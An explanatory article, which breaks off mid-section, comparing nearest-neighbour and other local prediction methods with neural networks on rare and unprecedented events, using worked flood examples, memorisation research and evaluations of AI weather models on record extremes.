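# Local and global models for rare events: when nearest neighbours predict better than neural networks

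## What is the difference between a local and a global prediction?

Local and global models both use past cases, each a set of inputs and the outcome that followed, to predict the outcome for a new set of inputs, called the query. A local model keeps the past cases and bases each prediction on those most similar to the query. The best-known local method averages the outcomes of the nearest cases. A global model fits one set of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a formula, to all the cases and uses that formula for every query. Linear regression and neural networks trained in the ordinary way are global models. Some researchers argue that local models do better in unusual conditions, because ordinary cases make up most of any data set and therefore dominate a global fit.

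Forecasters also use "global model" in a different sense, to mean one model trained on many separate time series, as opposed to a local model, which is fitted to a single series. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) call this "an unfortunate overlap in terminology" in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026) use the forecasting sense in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, where they report that a global neural network outperformed local models on more than 40,000 series.

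### Averaging the nearest cases

The simplest local method is k-nearest-neighbour regression. It needs a measure of distance between cases and a number k, the neighbourhood size. For a query x, the method ranks the past cases by distance from x and averages the outcomes of the k closest:

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} y_{(i)}(x)$$

Here $y_{(i)}(x)$ is the outcome of the i-th closest case. Suppose a town has records of six storms.

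| Rainfall (mm) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the river (cm) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 60 | 100 |

Forecasters now expect 85 mm. With k = 2, the nearest neighbours are the storms of 80 and 100 mm, and the prediction is (60 + 100)/2 = 80 cm. With k = 3, the 40 mm storm is also included and the prediction drops to 56 cm. With k = 6, the prediction is the average of all six storms, 30 cm, whatever the forecast.

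The plain average counts the 100 mm storm as heavily as the 80 mm storm, although the 80 mm storm is three times closer to the query. A weighted form corrects this. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, give the version that Nadaraya and Watson proposed separately in 1964:

$$\hat y(x)=\frac{\sum_i K\!\left(d(x,x_i)/h\right)y_i}{\sum_i K\!\left(d(x,x_i)/h\right)}$$

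The kernel K turns a distance d into a weight that shrinks as the distance grows, and the bandwidth h sets how fast the weight shrinks. With a bell-shaped (Gaussian) kernel and a bandwidth of 10 mm, the storms of 80 and 100 mm get weights of 0.88 and 0.32, the other four get almost no weight, and the prediction is about 71 cm.

Locally weighted linear regression goes a step further and fits a straight line near the query instead of taking an average there. It chooses the intercept a and slope b that minimise the weighted squared errors, then reads the line off at x:

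$$(\hat a,\hat b)=\arg\min_{a,b}\sum_i K\!\left(\frac{d(x,x_i)}{h}\right)(y_i-a-bx_i)^2,\qquad \hat y(x)=\hat a+\hat b\,x$$

In the example, the line passes almost exactly through the two heavy storms, rises 2 cm per millimetre, and predicts 70 cm. *Locally Weighted Learning* (Atkeson, Moore and Schaal, 1997), a survey of these methods, uses a physical analogy in which each data point pulls on a rod through a vertical spring, and springs nearer the query are stiffer. The rod must stay level as it slides up and down for a weighted average, but it can also tilt for local linear regression. A new query resets the stiffness of every spring, so the rod settles in a different position.

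A global straight line, fitted by ordinary least squares, gives all six storms equal weight. It predicts a rise of 72 cm for the 85 mm storm, which is close to the local predictions. For a 10 mm storm, however, it predicts that the river will *fall* by more than 10 cm. The same slope and intercept have to fit both light and heavy storms, and in this small data set the line fits the light storms poorly.

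Local methods also have a weakness, because their predictions depend on how distance is measured. With rainfall as the only input, there is little to decide. A model that also uses soil moisture needs a rule for how many millimetres of rain are equivalent to one percentage point of moisture, and different rules give different neighbours. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice can make prediction impossible. They add that practitioners can learn the distance from data, for instance with a neural network, so the two kinds of model can work together.

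### Training a neural network

A neural network is a global formula that, unlike a straight line, can bend differently in different places. Its nodes are arranged in layers. Each node multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the results, adds a constant, applies a fixed nonlinear function and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer produces one number, the prediction.

Czasonis, Kritzman and Turkington (2025), in *A Transparent Alternative to Neural Networks with An Application to Predicting Volatility*, lay out the training procedure step by step. The weights and constants, written together as θ, start at random values. The training program computes a prediction for a past case, compares it with the known outcome, and works out how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on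 to the next case. Over many rounds these small steps push down the average error over all n cases:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-f(x_i;\theta)\right)^2$$

The learning rate γ sets the size of each step. One pass through the cases is an epoch. With enough epochs, a large network can reproduce its training outcomes almost perfectly, including the variation due to chance, so practitioners hold some cases back and stop training when the error on those no longer improves. After training, the network predicts from its final parameters alone, without using the cases again.

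Adding a case to a local model means storing it, while adding one to a network means more training, which can disturb what the network already did well. Atkeson and colleagues describe an experiment on a simulated robot arm with two joints. A neural network and a locally weighted regression each learned the arm's dynamics from 1,000 random samples, and both then predicted 1,000 fresh samples well. Both were then trained on ten attempts at one movement, and both learned it. The locally weighted regression stayed accurate on the random samples, but the network lost its accuracy on them, even when its hidden units were raised from 10 to as many as 100.

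An obvious objection is that the second round of training left out the original samples. A network retrained on old and new cases together would still be a global model. Atkeson and colleagues grant the objection but argue that a method which retains all past data has become a "lazy" learner, one that puts off the work until a query arrives, and might as well weight the data locally. That goes a bit far, because keeping old data for retraining differs from looking it up for each query.

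Any model, even a neural network, can be made local, so the form of its formula does not determine whether it is local or global. To make a model local, we multiply each case's error by a weight that falls with distance from the query and minimise the weighted total, which gives a separate set of parameters for each query. *The General Theory of Localization Methods* (2026) defines local supervised learning this way.

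In *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) compared a global neural network with local ones on 1,000 noisy points from the Doppler function, a standard test curve that oscillates rapidly near zero and varies slowly farther out. The global network, which had 16 hidden units and was trained on all the points, fitted the slow part accurately but smoothed out the oscillations. For the local predictions, they trained a new network with five hidden units for each query, using only the five nearest points. Over 50 simulated data sets, the median squared error was 0.003 for the local networks and 0.023 for the global one. They argue that a larger global network would not have solved the problem, because least squares counts every error equally, so a network flexible enough to fit the oscillations would fit noise elsewhere.

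This is good evidence that a local fit can help where a relation is uneven, but weaker evidence about rare events. The points were spread evenly along the curve, so those in the difficult region near zero were not rare.

### Squared error, bias and variance

Both kinds of model usually aim at the same target. If errors count by their squares, the best possible prediction is the conditional mean, the average outcome given the inputs, which Chen and Shah write as $\eta(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x]$. The proof is short. For any prediction f(x), the expected squared error splits into two parts:

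$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-f(x))^2\mid X=x\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-\eta(x))^2\mid X=x\right]+\left(\eta(x)-f(x)\right)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the prediction, and it is zero when f(x) equals η(x). The best prediction under squared error can be a value that never occurs. Suppose that under identical conditions nine storms in ten raise the river by 10 cm and the tenth raises it by 110 cm. The conditional mean is 20 cm, and predicting it gives a mean squared error of 900 cm², compared with 1,000 cm² for predicting 10 cm.

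Since neither kind of model knows the conditional mean, each has to estimate it, and the estimates go wrong in two ways. Imagine collecting the data many times over and making a prediction from each collection. Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the conditional mean. Variance measures how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. The expected squared error at a query is then

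$$\text{noise}+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

where the noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict from the inputs.

Suppose the gauge read 20 cm too high during the 80 mm storm. This error would raise the forecast for 85 mm by 20 cm with k = 1, by 10 cm with k = 2, and by only about 3 cm with k = 6. But the forecast with k = 6 was 30 cm, even though the river rose by 60 and 100 cm in two similar storms. Increasing k therefore reduces variance but increases bias. In a global model, the same trade-off depends on the number of parameters and the length of training.

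### Early history

Local prediction is much older than computers. Chen and Shah trace it to the *Book of Optics*, written in the early 11th century, in which Alhazen explained visual recognition as matching an object to the most similar one seen before. He also allowed for rejecting the match if the object was too unlike all of them. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges formalised the k-nearest-neighbour method in a 1951 technical report. In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed that, given unlimited data, a nearest-neighbour classifier makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier. Unlimited data would give every kind of case close neighbours, but in real data rare events are the least likely to have them.

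Meteorologists ran into the shortage of close matches early. They call a past state similar to the present one an analogue, and can use what followed it as a forecast. Platzer and Chapron credit the term to Edward Lorenz, who used analogues in 1969 to study how fast small differences between two states of the atmosphere grow. Dockery describes this work in *An Analytic Study of the Predictability of the Flow in a Dish-Pan*, a 1972 thesis that Lorenz supervised. Lorenz took five years of data at three pressure levels and compared over 400,000 pairs of states from the same season in different years. He found no good matches. Even the closest pair differed by more than half the average difference, and Lorenz estimated that finding a pair that differed by only half the average would take 140 years of records. Dockery then looked for analogues in a hundred photographs of a rotating, heated pan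 of water that imitates the atmosphere, and found many mediocre ones but no good ones.

In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers working on case-based reasoning applied the same idea to non-numerical problems, with programs that retrieved a similar past problem and adapted its solution. Fitting a model to the neighbours, instead of only looking them up, began earlier. Atkeson and colleagues list researchers who fitted surfaces to nearby points from the late 1960s on, and credit Christopher Atkeson's work from 1988 with bringing locally weighted regression into machine learning. Bottou and Vapnik (1992), in *Local Learning Algorithms*, used local training for classification. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou recalls applying the approach to a benchmark of handwritten characters at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where its 3.3% error rate beat all previous systems. But it was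 slow, and three months later a colleague, Patrice Simard, reached 2.5% with a different method.

In 1997 Atkeson and colleagues surveyed applications of local methods, from robot control to fermentation and exchange rates. Results were already mixed. In a 1996 comparison they cite, by Lawrence and others, local regression outperformed neural networks on half of the benchmarks.

### Three meanings of "unusual"

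Whether a local or a global model predicts better in unusual conditions depends on which of three situations "unusual" refers to.

The 85 mm storm is a rare event, meaning that the data contain at least one example of it, but only a few. A local model can use the two heavy storms and ignore the light ones, but its forecast then rests on only two readings. The argument for local models is most plausible in this situation, though experiments are needed to determine whether the reduction in bias outweighs the extra variance.

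A storm of 110 mm would be larger than any in the data. The two nearest neighbours still give 80 cm, and the kernel-weighted average gives 99 cm. No weighted average of past outcomes can exceed 100 cm, the largest on record. The local line gives 120 cm, but this assumes that the river keeps rising at the same rate, which fails if it bursts its banks. Chen and Shah illustrate the general difficulty with a query far out in the tail of a bell curve. Its nearest neighbours are far away, so their average misleads unless the relation is very smooth. A global model has no examples there either, so its prediction depends on how its formula continues beyond the data.

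The remaining possibility is that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. Suppose the town dredges the river, and a storm of 85 mm now raises it by only 30 cm. Old storms with similar rainfall are still close matches, but they belong to another regime, a set of conditions in which a different relation held. A forecast of 70 or 80 cm is wrong whether it comes from stored cases or from parameters fitted to them. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a method learned from and the data it is used on. A local model can adapt once it includes storms from after the dredging, provided its measure of distance separates them from the old ones. If distance depends on rainfall alone, the old storms will still be among the neighbours.

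## Why might past cases predict better than a fitted model when conditions are unusual?

Training a global model usually means minimising its average error over all past cases, and an average counts each kind of case in proportion to its frequency. If unusual cases make up a share π of the data, the average error is

$$L=(1-\pi)\,L_{\text{ordinary}}+\pi\,L_{\text{unusual}}$$

When 2% of cases are unusual (π = 0.02), cutting the error on ordinary cases by 0.01 improves the average as much as cutting the error on unusual cases by 0.49. A model too simple to fit both kinds of case will therefore fit the ordinary ones. A more flexible model may be able to fit both, but it tends to learn the ordinary ones first, and if training stops early it may never fit the unusual ones. A local model avoids this trade-off because it gives dissimilar cases no weight, and it can use an unusual case after a single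 occurrence.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *xTime* that time-series forecasting methods are designed to perform well overall, which biases them towards the frequent patterns of normal periods, so they underestimate the severity of extremes. In *This new forecasting model is better than machine learning, researchers say*, Vereckey quotes the finance researcher Kritzman, who goes further and says that unusual events carry more information than common ones.

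### Two regimes in one data set

A small example shows the argument under the most favourable conditions. Suppose a data set holds 1,000 cases. In 980 ordinary cases, the outcome y equals the input x. In the other 20, recorded under stress, y = −x. Within each group, x is +1 in half the cases and −1 in the other half. A second input, the stress indicator s, is 0 for ordinary cases and 5 for stress cases. The stress cases make up 2% of the data, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (Shyalika, Wickramarachchi and Sheth, 2023) calls events with a frequency of 1–5% "very rare".

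The global model is a linear formula, ŷ = a + bx + cs, fitted by least squares. Outcomes average zero in both groups, so a and c come out as zero. The slope b is the average of x times y, which is +1 for every ordinary case and −1 for every stress case:

$$b=\frac{980-20}{1000}=0.96$$

The model predicts 0.96x regardless of the stress indicator. Its squared error is 0.04² = 0.0016 on an ordinary case and 1.96² = 3.84 on a stress case. The average over all cases is only 0.078, compared with 1 for always predicting zero, so by the usual measure the model explains 92% of the variation. Under stress, however, predicting zero would be much more accurate than using the model.

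A stress query at x = +1 exactly matches ten stored cases. The other ten stress cases are at distance 2, and the closest ordinary case is at distance 5. With k = 10, the local model averages the outcomes of the ten matching cases, which are all −1, and correctly predicts −1. A larger k would mix in cases with other outcomes.

### Limited flexibility

This comparison is not quite fair to global models, because the linear formula has only one slope for x. Adding the product of x and s as a third input removes the problem. Least squares then finds

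$$\hat y=x-0.4\,xs$$

which equals x when s = 0 and −x when s = 5. The new model is still global, yet it makes no errors. The original model failed because it was too rigid, and being global was not the cause.

Giving rare cases more weight does not make up for a model's lack of flexibility. If each stress case counts 49 times, the two groups have equal influence, the slope drops to zero, and the model is wrong by 1 in both regimes.

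| Model | Squared error, ordinary | Squared error, stress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in x and s | 0.0016 | 3.84 | 0.078 |
| Same, each stress case counted 49 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, with the product xs added | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li and colleagues add flexibility in a different way, by training a separate neural network for each level of rarity. The networks for rarer events learn partly from those for less rare ones, and another trained component combines the outputs. The method doesn't look up past cases at prediction time, and they report improvements of 3% to 78% on extreme events.

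With a local model, nobody has to know in advance which product of inputs to add. Two inputs form only one pair, but 30 inputs form 435. A neural network can also represent such interactions without anyone specifying them, but training may not find the ones that matter only in rare cases.

### Stopping early

Suppose the model has a separate slope for each regime, b₀ for ordinary cases and b₁ for stress cases. Both start at zero, and training proceeds in very small steps down the average squared error. The distance between each slope and its correct value then shrinks exponentially with training time t, at a rate set by the regime's share of the data:

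$$1-b_0=e^{-2(0.98)t},\qquad 1+b_1=e^{-2(0.02)t}$$

Training corrects the ordinary slope 49 times as fast as the stress slope. When the ordinary slope reaches 0.99, the stress slope has moved only from 0 to −0.09, although its correct value is −1. The average error has by then fallen from 1 to 0.017, so someone watching only the average could easily conclude that training was finished.

*Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in very wide networks. The time needed to fit a function near a given point was inversely proportional to the density of training data there, and it rose steeply for functions that oscillate rapidly. This makes early stopping difficult when the data are noisy, because by the time a network has learned a smooth signal where data are sparse, it has also begun to fit the noise where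 data are dense. If training stops early enough to suit the ordinary cases, the network has not yet learned the signal for the rare ones.

Language models also learn common material first. In *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025), the error on frequent data fell quickly early in training, and the error on rarer data fell later. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learned rarer tokens (words or word fragments) substantially later, across the whole range of frequencies.

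### Memorising single examples

Many networks train for much longer than this. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, noted that deep learning algorithms typically fit 95–100% of their training labels, including those of outliers and mislabelled images, even when they get only 50–80% right on new data. Feldman argued that this close fit, which textbook theory classed as overfitting, is necessary when data have a long tail. A long tail consists of many kinds of case that are individually rare but together make up a substantial share of the data.

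Feldman defined memorisation by comparing training with and without an example. For a training algorithm A, a data set S and an example i with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$,

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here h is the trained model. The score is close to 1 if the model gets the example right after training on it but would have got it wrong otherwise.

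Consider a training set of n photographs in which one species of bird appears only once. Perhaps about one photograph in n shows that species, in which case more will turn up later and learning from this one will help. Or perhaps the photograph is a freak that will almost never recur. A single example cannot settle which it is, so a learner that skips the freaks also skips useful cases. Feldman put a price on this:

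$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{best possible error}+\tau_1\times\text{expected number of one-off examples not fitted}$$

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

In this formula, α is the frequency of a kind of case, and τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once in n examples. Feldman's illustration has 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds of case, and the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind, and each one that a learner fails to fit lowers its accuracy by about 0.47/n. With ten equally common classes, a learner that can only guess the labels of these examples gets nine in ten of them wrong. The best possible error is about 15%, and this learner's error is about 7 percentage points higher.

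The result depends on the assumptions that the rest of the data does not reveal the one-off example's label and that labelling it correctly helps the model label similar examples. Feldman points out that the second assumption suits nearest-neighbour rules and expects it to hold for deep networks too.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory, which assumed an idealised model of data, on real networks. Retraining without each example would have taken millions of runs, so they trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets. They gave each example a memorisation score by comparing the networks trained with it and those trained without it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6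 for removing the same number at random.

They also looked for pairs in which one memorised training image strongly affected accuracy on one test image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image. Retraining without the training images in these pairs cut accuracy on the affected test images from 72% to 45%. Some of this effect comes from how the data set was assembled, since the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those were similar images from different sources. In such pairs the networks behaved much like a nearest-neighbour method, because the prediction depended on one similar past case.

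More recent experiments have tested what happens when a network cannot memorise. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an image classifier trained on a version of ImageNet with images removed from some classes. With a penalty that blocked memorisation, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. For larger classes, the penalty helped only some of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) gives a related explanation for the effect of privacy protections, which limit how much a model can depend on any one example. Oddly written digits do not share the features of normal ones, so a network has to memorise their peculiarities, and the protections make that harder.

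A network may also be able to use memorised cases in ways that a nearest-neighbour average cannot. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, trained networks to add up the values of three images. Most of the training images were handwritten digits, but ten were unfamiliar characters that each appeared only once. The test inputs contained two of these characters, a combination that was not close to anything in the training data. Networks that processed each image separately before adding still did fairly well, with test losses of 0.14 to 0.18. Adding strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that prevented memorisation, raised these losses to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that mixed the three images from the first layer had a loss of about 23 with or without weight decay. So whether a network can combine rare cases depends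 on its design as well as on memorisation.

### Competition for capacity

These results show that a large network can learn from a single example, but small networks may fail to learn even from many. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (*Why Larger Models Learn More*, 2026) trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 regression tasks, some much rarer than others. In their theory, each feature of a task has a utility, equal to the task's share of the data multiplied by how much of the outcome the feature explains. A network with room for N features keeps the N with the highest utility. A narrow network is therefore less likely to learn the rare tasks, even if it could learn any one of them on its own.

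Huang and colleagues also observed networks forgetting the rare task during training. They withheld the task for up to 1,280 steps, then presented the missed examples in one batch to keep its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch, but updates for the common tasks overwrote it before the next batch arrived. Wide networks retained more of it and improved with later batches. The researchers found the same pattern when they inserted artificial tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks.

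Sometimes the failure is abrupt. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people into web text. When biographies made up 20% of the mixture, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts, even after about 3,000 exposures to each biography. They compare training to packing a knapsack, because a model with limited capacity stores whatever reduces its average error most. Below a certain share of the mixture, storing the biographies reduces that error less than using the same capacity for other text. Using fewer biographies, so that each one recurred more often, helped the models memorise more facts overall.

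This is the strongest support for the argument from limited flexibility. A local model could have used any of those biographies after storing it once. But the models in both studies had at most 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and larger models had lower thresholds. The threshold therefore depends on the size of the network and on what else it has to learn.

### Networks as weighted sums of past cases

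A result about very wide networks blurs the distinction between predicting from stored cases and predicting from fitted parameters. Consider how a small training step changes the prediction f(x) for a query x. Each training case shifts the parameters in a direction that reduces its own error, and the shifted parameters then change the prediction for x. Adding up these effects gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i-f(x_i)\right)\Theta(x,x_i),\qquad \Theta(x,x_i)=\sum_p\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_p}\frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial\theta_p}$$

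where γ is the learning rate and p runs over the parameters. The function Θ is called the neural tangent kernel. It measures similarity in the sense that matters for training: two inputs are similar if changing the parameters moves their predictions together. A training case with a large error pulls the prediction for x strongly if the two are similar and hardly at all if they are not.

In an ordinary network this kernel starts out random and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, the kernel approaches a fixed function and stays constant. They could then work out where training on squared error ends. Averaged over random starting parameters, the final prediction is

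$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(x)\,y_i,\qquad w(x)=K^{-1}\kappa(x)$$

Here κ(x) lists the similarities between the query and each training case, and the matrix K holds the similarities among the training cases. The prediction is a weighted combination of past outcomes, like the kernel-weighted average of storms, but the weights can be negative and need not add up to one. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) extends the idea to networks of any width, using a similarity measure that depends on the path the parameters took during training.

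Being a weighted combination of past outcomes does not make a model local, however. The linear model that failed in the two-regime example is one as well. For the stress query at x = +1, least squares gives a weight of 0.051 to each of the ten matching stress cases and 0.049 to each of the other ten. The 980 ordinary cases get only 0.001 or −0.001 each, but there are so many of them that they decide the result:

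$$\underbrace{-0.51}_{\text{matching stress}}+\underbrace{0.49}_{\text{other stress}}+\underbrace{0.98}_{\text{ordinary}}=0.96$$

Once the product of x and s is included, least squares gives a weight of 0.1 to each of the ten matching cases and zero to all the others. The local model with k = 10 uses the same weights, so the two models make the same prediction for this query, although they store different things and are computed differently. For a rare event, the important quantity is the total weight on cases from other regimes.

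How much a wide network relies on the most similar past cases depends on its design. *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2022) studies classifiers that are infinitely wide and infinitely deep. Their behaviour depends on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function applied at each node. One choice produces a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example. The popular ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, produces one that always predicts the most common class in the training data, and so never predicts a rare one. A third group of classifiers lies between these extremes and includes the best possible ones.

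According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), practical networks often operate far from the infinite-width limit, and their kernels adapt to the task, which can greatly reduce the amount of data they need. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that with a fixed kernel, nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the result, which "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Feldman and Zhang saw a sign that kernels adapt in their image classifiers. When they retrained only the last layer, on features from a network trained on all the data, 38 training images counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already mapped the unusual images close to others of the same class.

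A neural network can learn its own measure of similarity, which helps if the training data contain enough rare cases to show which differences matter. Otherwise, ordinary cases will largely determine what counts as similar, and the network may treat a rare case as an ordinary one.

### When the argument holds

As with the dredged river, a local model can only separate regimes that differ in its inputs. Without the stress indicator, a query at x = +1 has 500 equally close matches, of which 490 are ordinary and 10 come from periods of stress. Their outcomes average (490 − 10)/500 = 0.96, the same wrong answer the linear model gives.

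The regimes also have to differ by more than the noise. Suppose every outcome includes random noise with variance σ². Copying a single stored stress case then beats the linear model as long as σ² is below about 4. The limit is this high because stress completely reverses the relation. If stress only weakened the slope from 1 to 0.8, the limit would be about 0.04. Above the limit, one past case would predict worse than a formula fitted mostly to ordinary cases. Networks that memorise run the same risk. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising wrong labels can hurt accuracy when there are many of them.

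Past cases predict better only if the global model has failed to learn the rare regime. This is plausible for a rigid formula, a small network, or a network whose training stopped early or strongly limited memorisation. It is less plausible for a large network trained until it fits nearly every case, because such a network may already predict from the same few examples as a local model would. The stored cases must also be close to the query and come from a regime that still holds. For a new combination of rare features, as in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a network with a suitable design can do better than any average of neighbours.

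A modeller who knows that stress reverses the effect of x can add one term to a global model and estimate it from all 20 stress cases. A local model is more useful when the modeller can recognise periods of stress but does not know what they change.

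## Do neural networks really fail on record-breaking events?

If ordinary cases dominate the training of a global model, neural networks should do badly on extremes. Researchers have measured this best for weather. Their tests compare networks with a physics simulation rather than a local model, so the results can show whether networks are weak on extremes, but not whether nearest neighbours would do better.

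The simulation computes how the atmosphere changes from the equations that govern its motion, so it does not need past examples of similar heatwaves. An AI weather model is a neural network that takes the present state of the atmosphere, predicts the state some hours later, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. Most of these networks learn from ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather. Many are deterministic, meaning they give a single value for each place and time. Training on squared error pushes that value towards the conditional mean.

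### The records of 2018 and 2020

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three deterministic neural networks with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The networks are GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. A value counted as a record if it lay outside the 1979–2017 range for the same place and calendar month. By this definition, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020, excluding Antarctica.

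The numbers are large because every grid cell, about 28 km wide, counts separately, and a single heatwave covers many cells. A mild day in January can also be a heat record, though the same temperature would be ordinary in May. These events were unprecedented for their place and month, but the networks' training data often included similar temperatures from other places or seasons.

Over all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), and all three networks did better on wind. But on record-breaking events, HRES had the smaller error for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The pattern was the same in 2018. The networks forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke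 the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the local maximum, and conclude that the networks cannot extrapolate properly.

A later comparison by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, gives an idea of the size of the problem. It used the same definition of a record for 2022, with forecasts from one to ten days ahead. It replaced FuXi with Aurora, a newer network, and started all four models from the same estimate of the current weather. In the table, "missed" is the share of actual records that a model did not forecast, and "false" is the share of its forecast records that did not happen.

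| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |

The networks missed far more records than HRES, especially wind records. But when they forecast a heat or cold record, they were right more often than HRES was.

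### Storms stronger than any in training

Comparisons like these cannot establish why a network misses an event, but an experiment by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) could. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, they deleted the strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, another AI weather model. This turned those storms into "gray swans", events that are physically possible but so rare that the data contain no example of them.

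Storms are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. The researchers removed every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, which excluded roughly all category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. As a control, they removed a random quarter but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version and tested them on 20 category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

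The networks trained on the full data forecast the strengthening of these storms fairly well, though they underestimated it somewhat, and the control networks did about as well. The networks trained without strong storms forecast pressures barely below 980 hPa, while category 5 begins at around 970 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. They still forecast everyday weather and the storms' paths as well as the other networks did, so an average score would not have revealed the failure.

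The experiment separates rare events from unprecedented ones. Category 5 storms were rare in the full training data, and the networks predicted them reasonably well. The networks failed when the training data contained no such storms. This supports the claim that networks extrapolate badly, but not the claim that ordinary cases keep them from learning rare ones. A nearest-neighbour average would have failed on the same storms, since it cannot fall outside the range of its stored outcomes.

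An event can also be unprecedented in one region but not in others. Sun and colleagues trained more networks after removing strong storms from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These networks did much better on category 5 storms in that basin, evidently because they had learned from storms in the other. Equally deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, because different processes drive them.

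The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 is a natural example. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 mm fell on the area in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's network AIFS both forecast peaks of more than 50 mm, while FuXi's forecast peak was below 33 mm. The researchers found many similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and no evidence that the networks had extrapolated from lighter rain in Dubai. A local model could use the same storms if its measure of distance did not restrict it to nearby places.

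### The forecaster's dilemma

A weakness of the comparison on records is that it scores forecasts only when the outcome was extreme. Suppose an outcome follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and nothing known in advance helps to predict it. The best forecast under squared error is 0. Always forecasting +1 gives a larger average error over all outcomes, but a smaller one if we count only outcomes above 2, about 2.3% of the total.

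| Forecast | Squared error, all outcomes | Squared error, outcomes above 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.0 | 5.75 |
| Always +1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One past outcome, picked at random | 2.0 | 6.75 |

For a constant forecast c, the error on those outcomes is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-c)^2\mid Y>2\right]=5.75-4.75\,c+c^2$$

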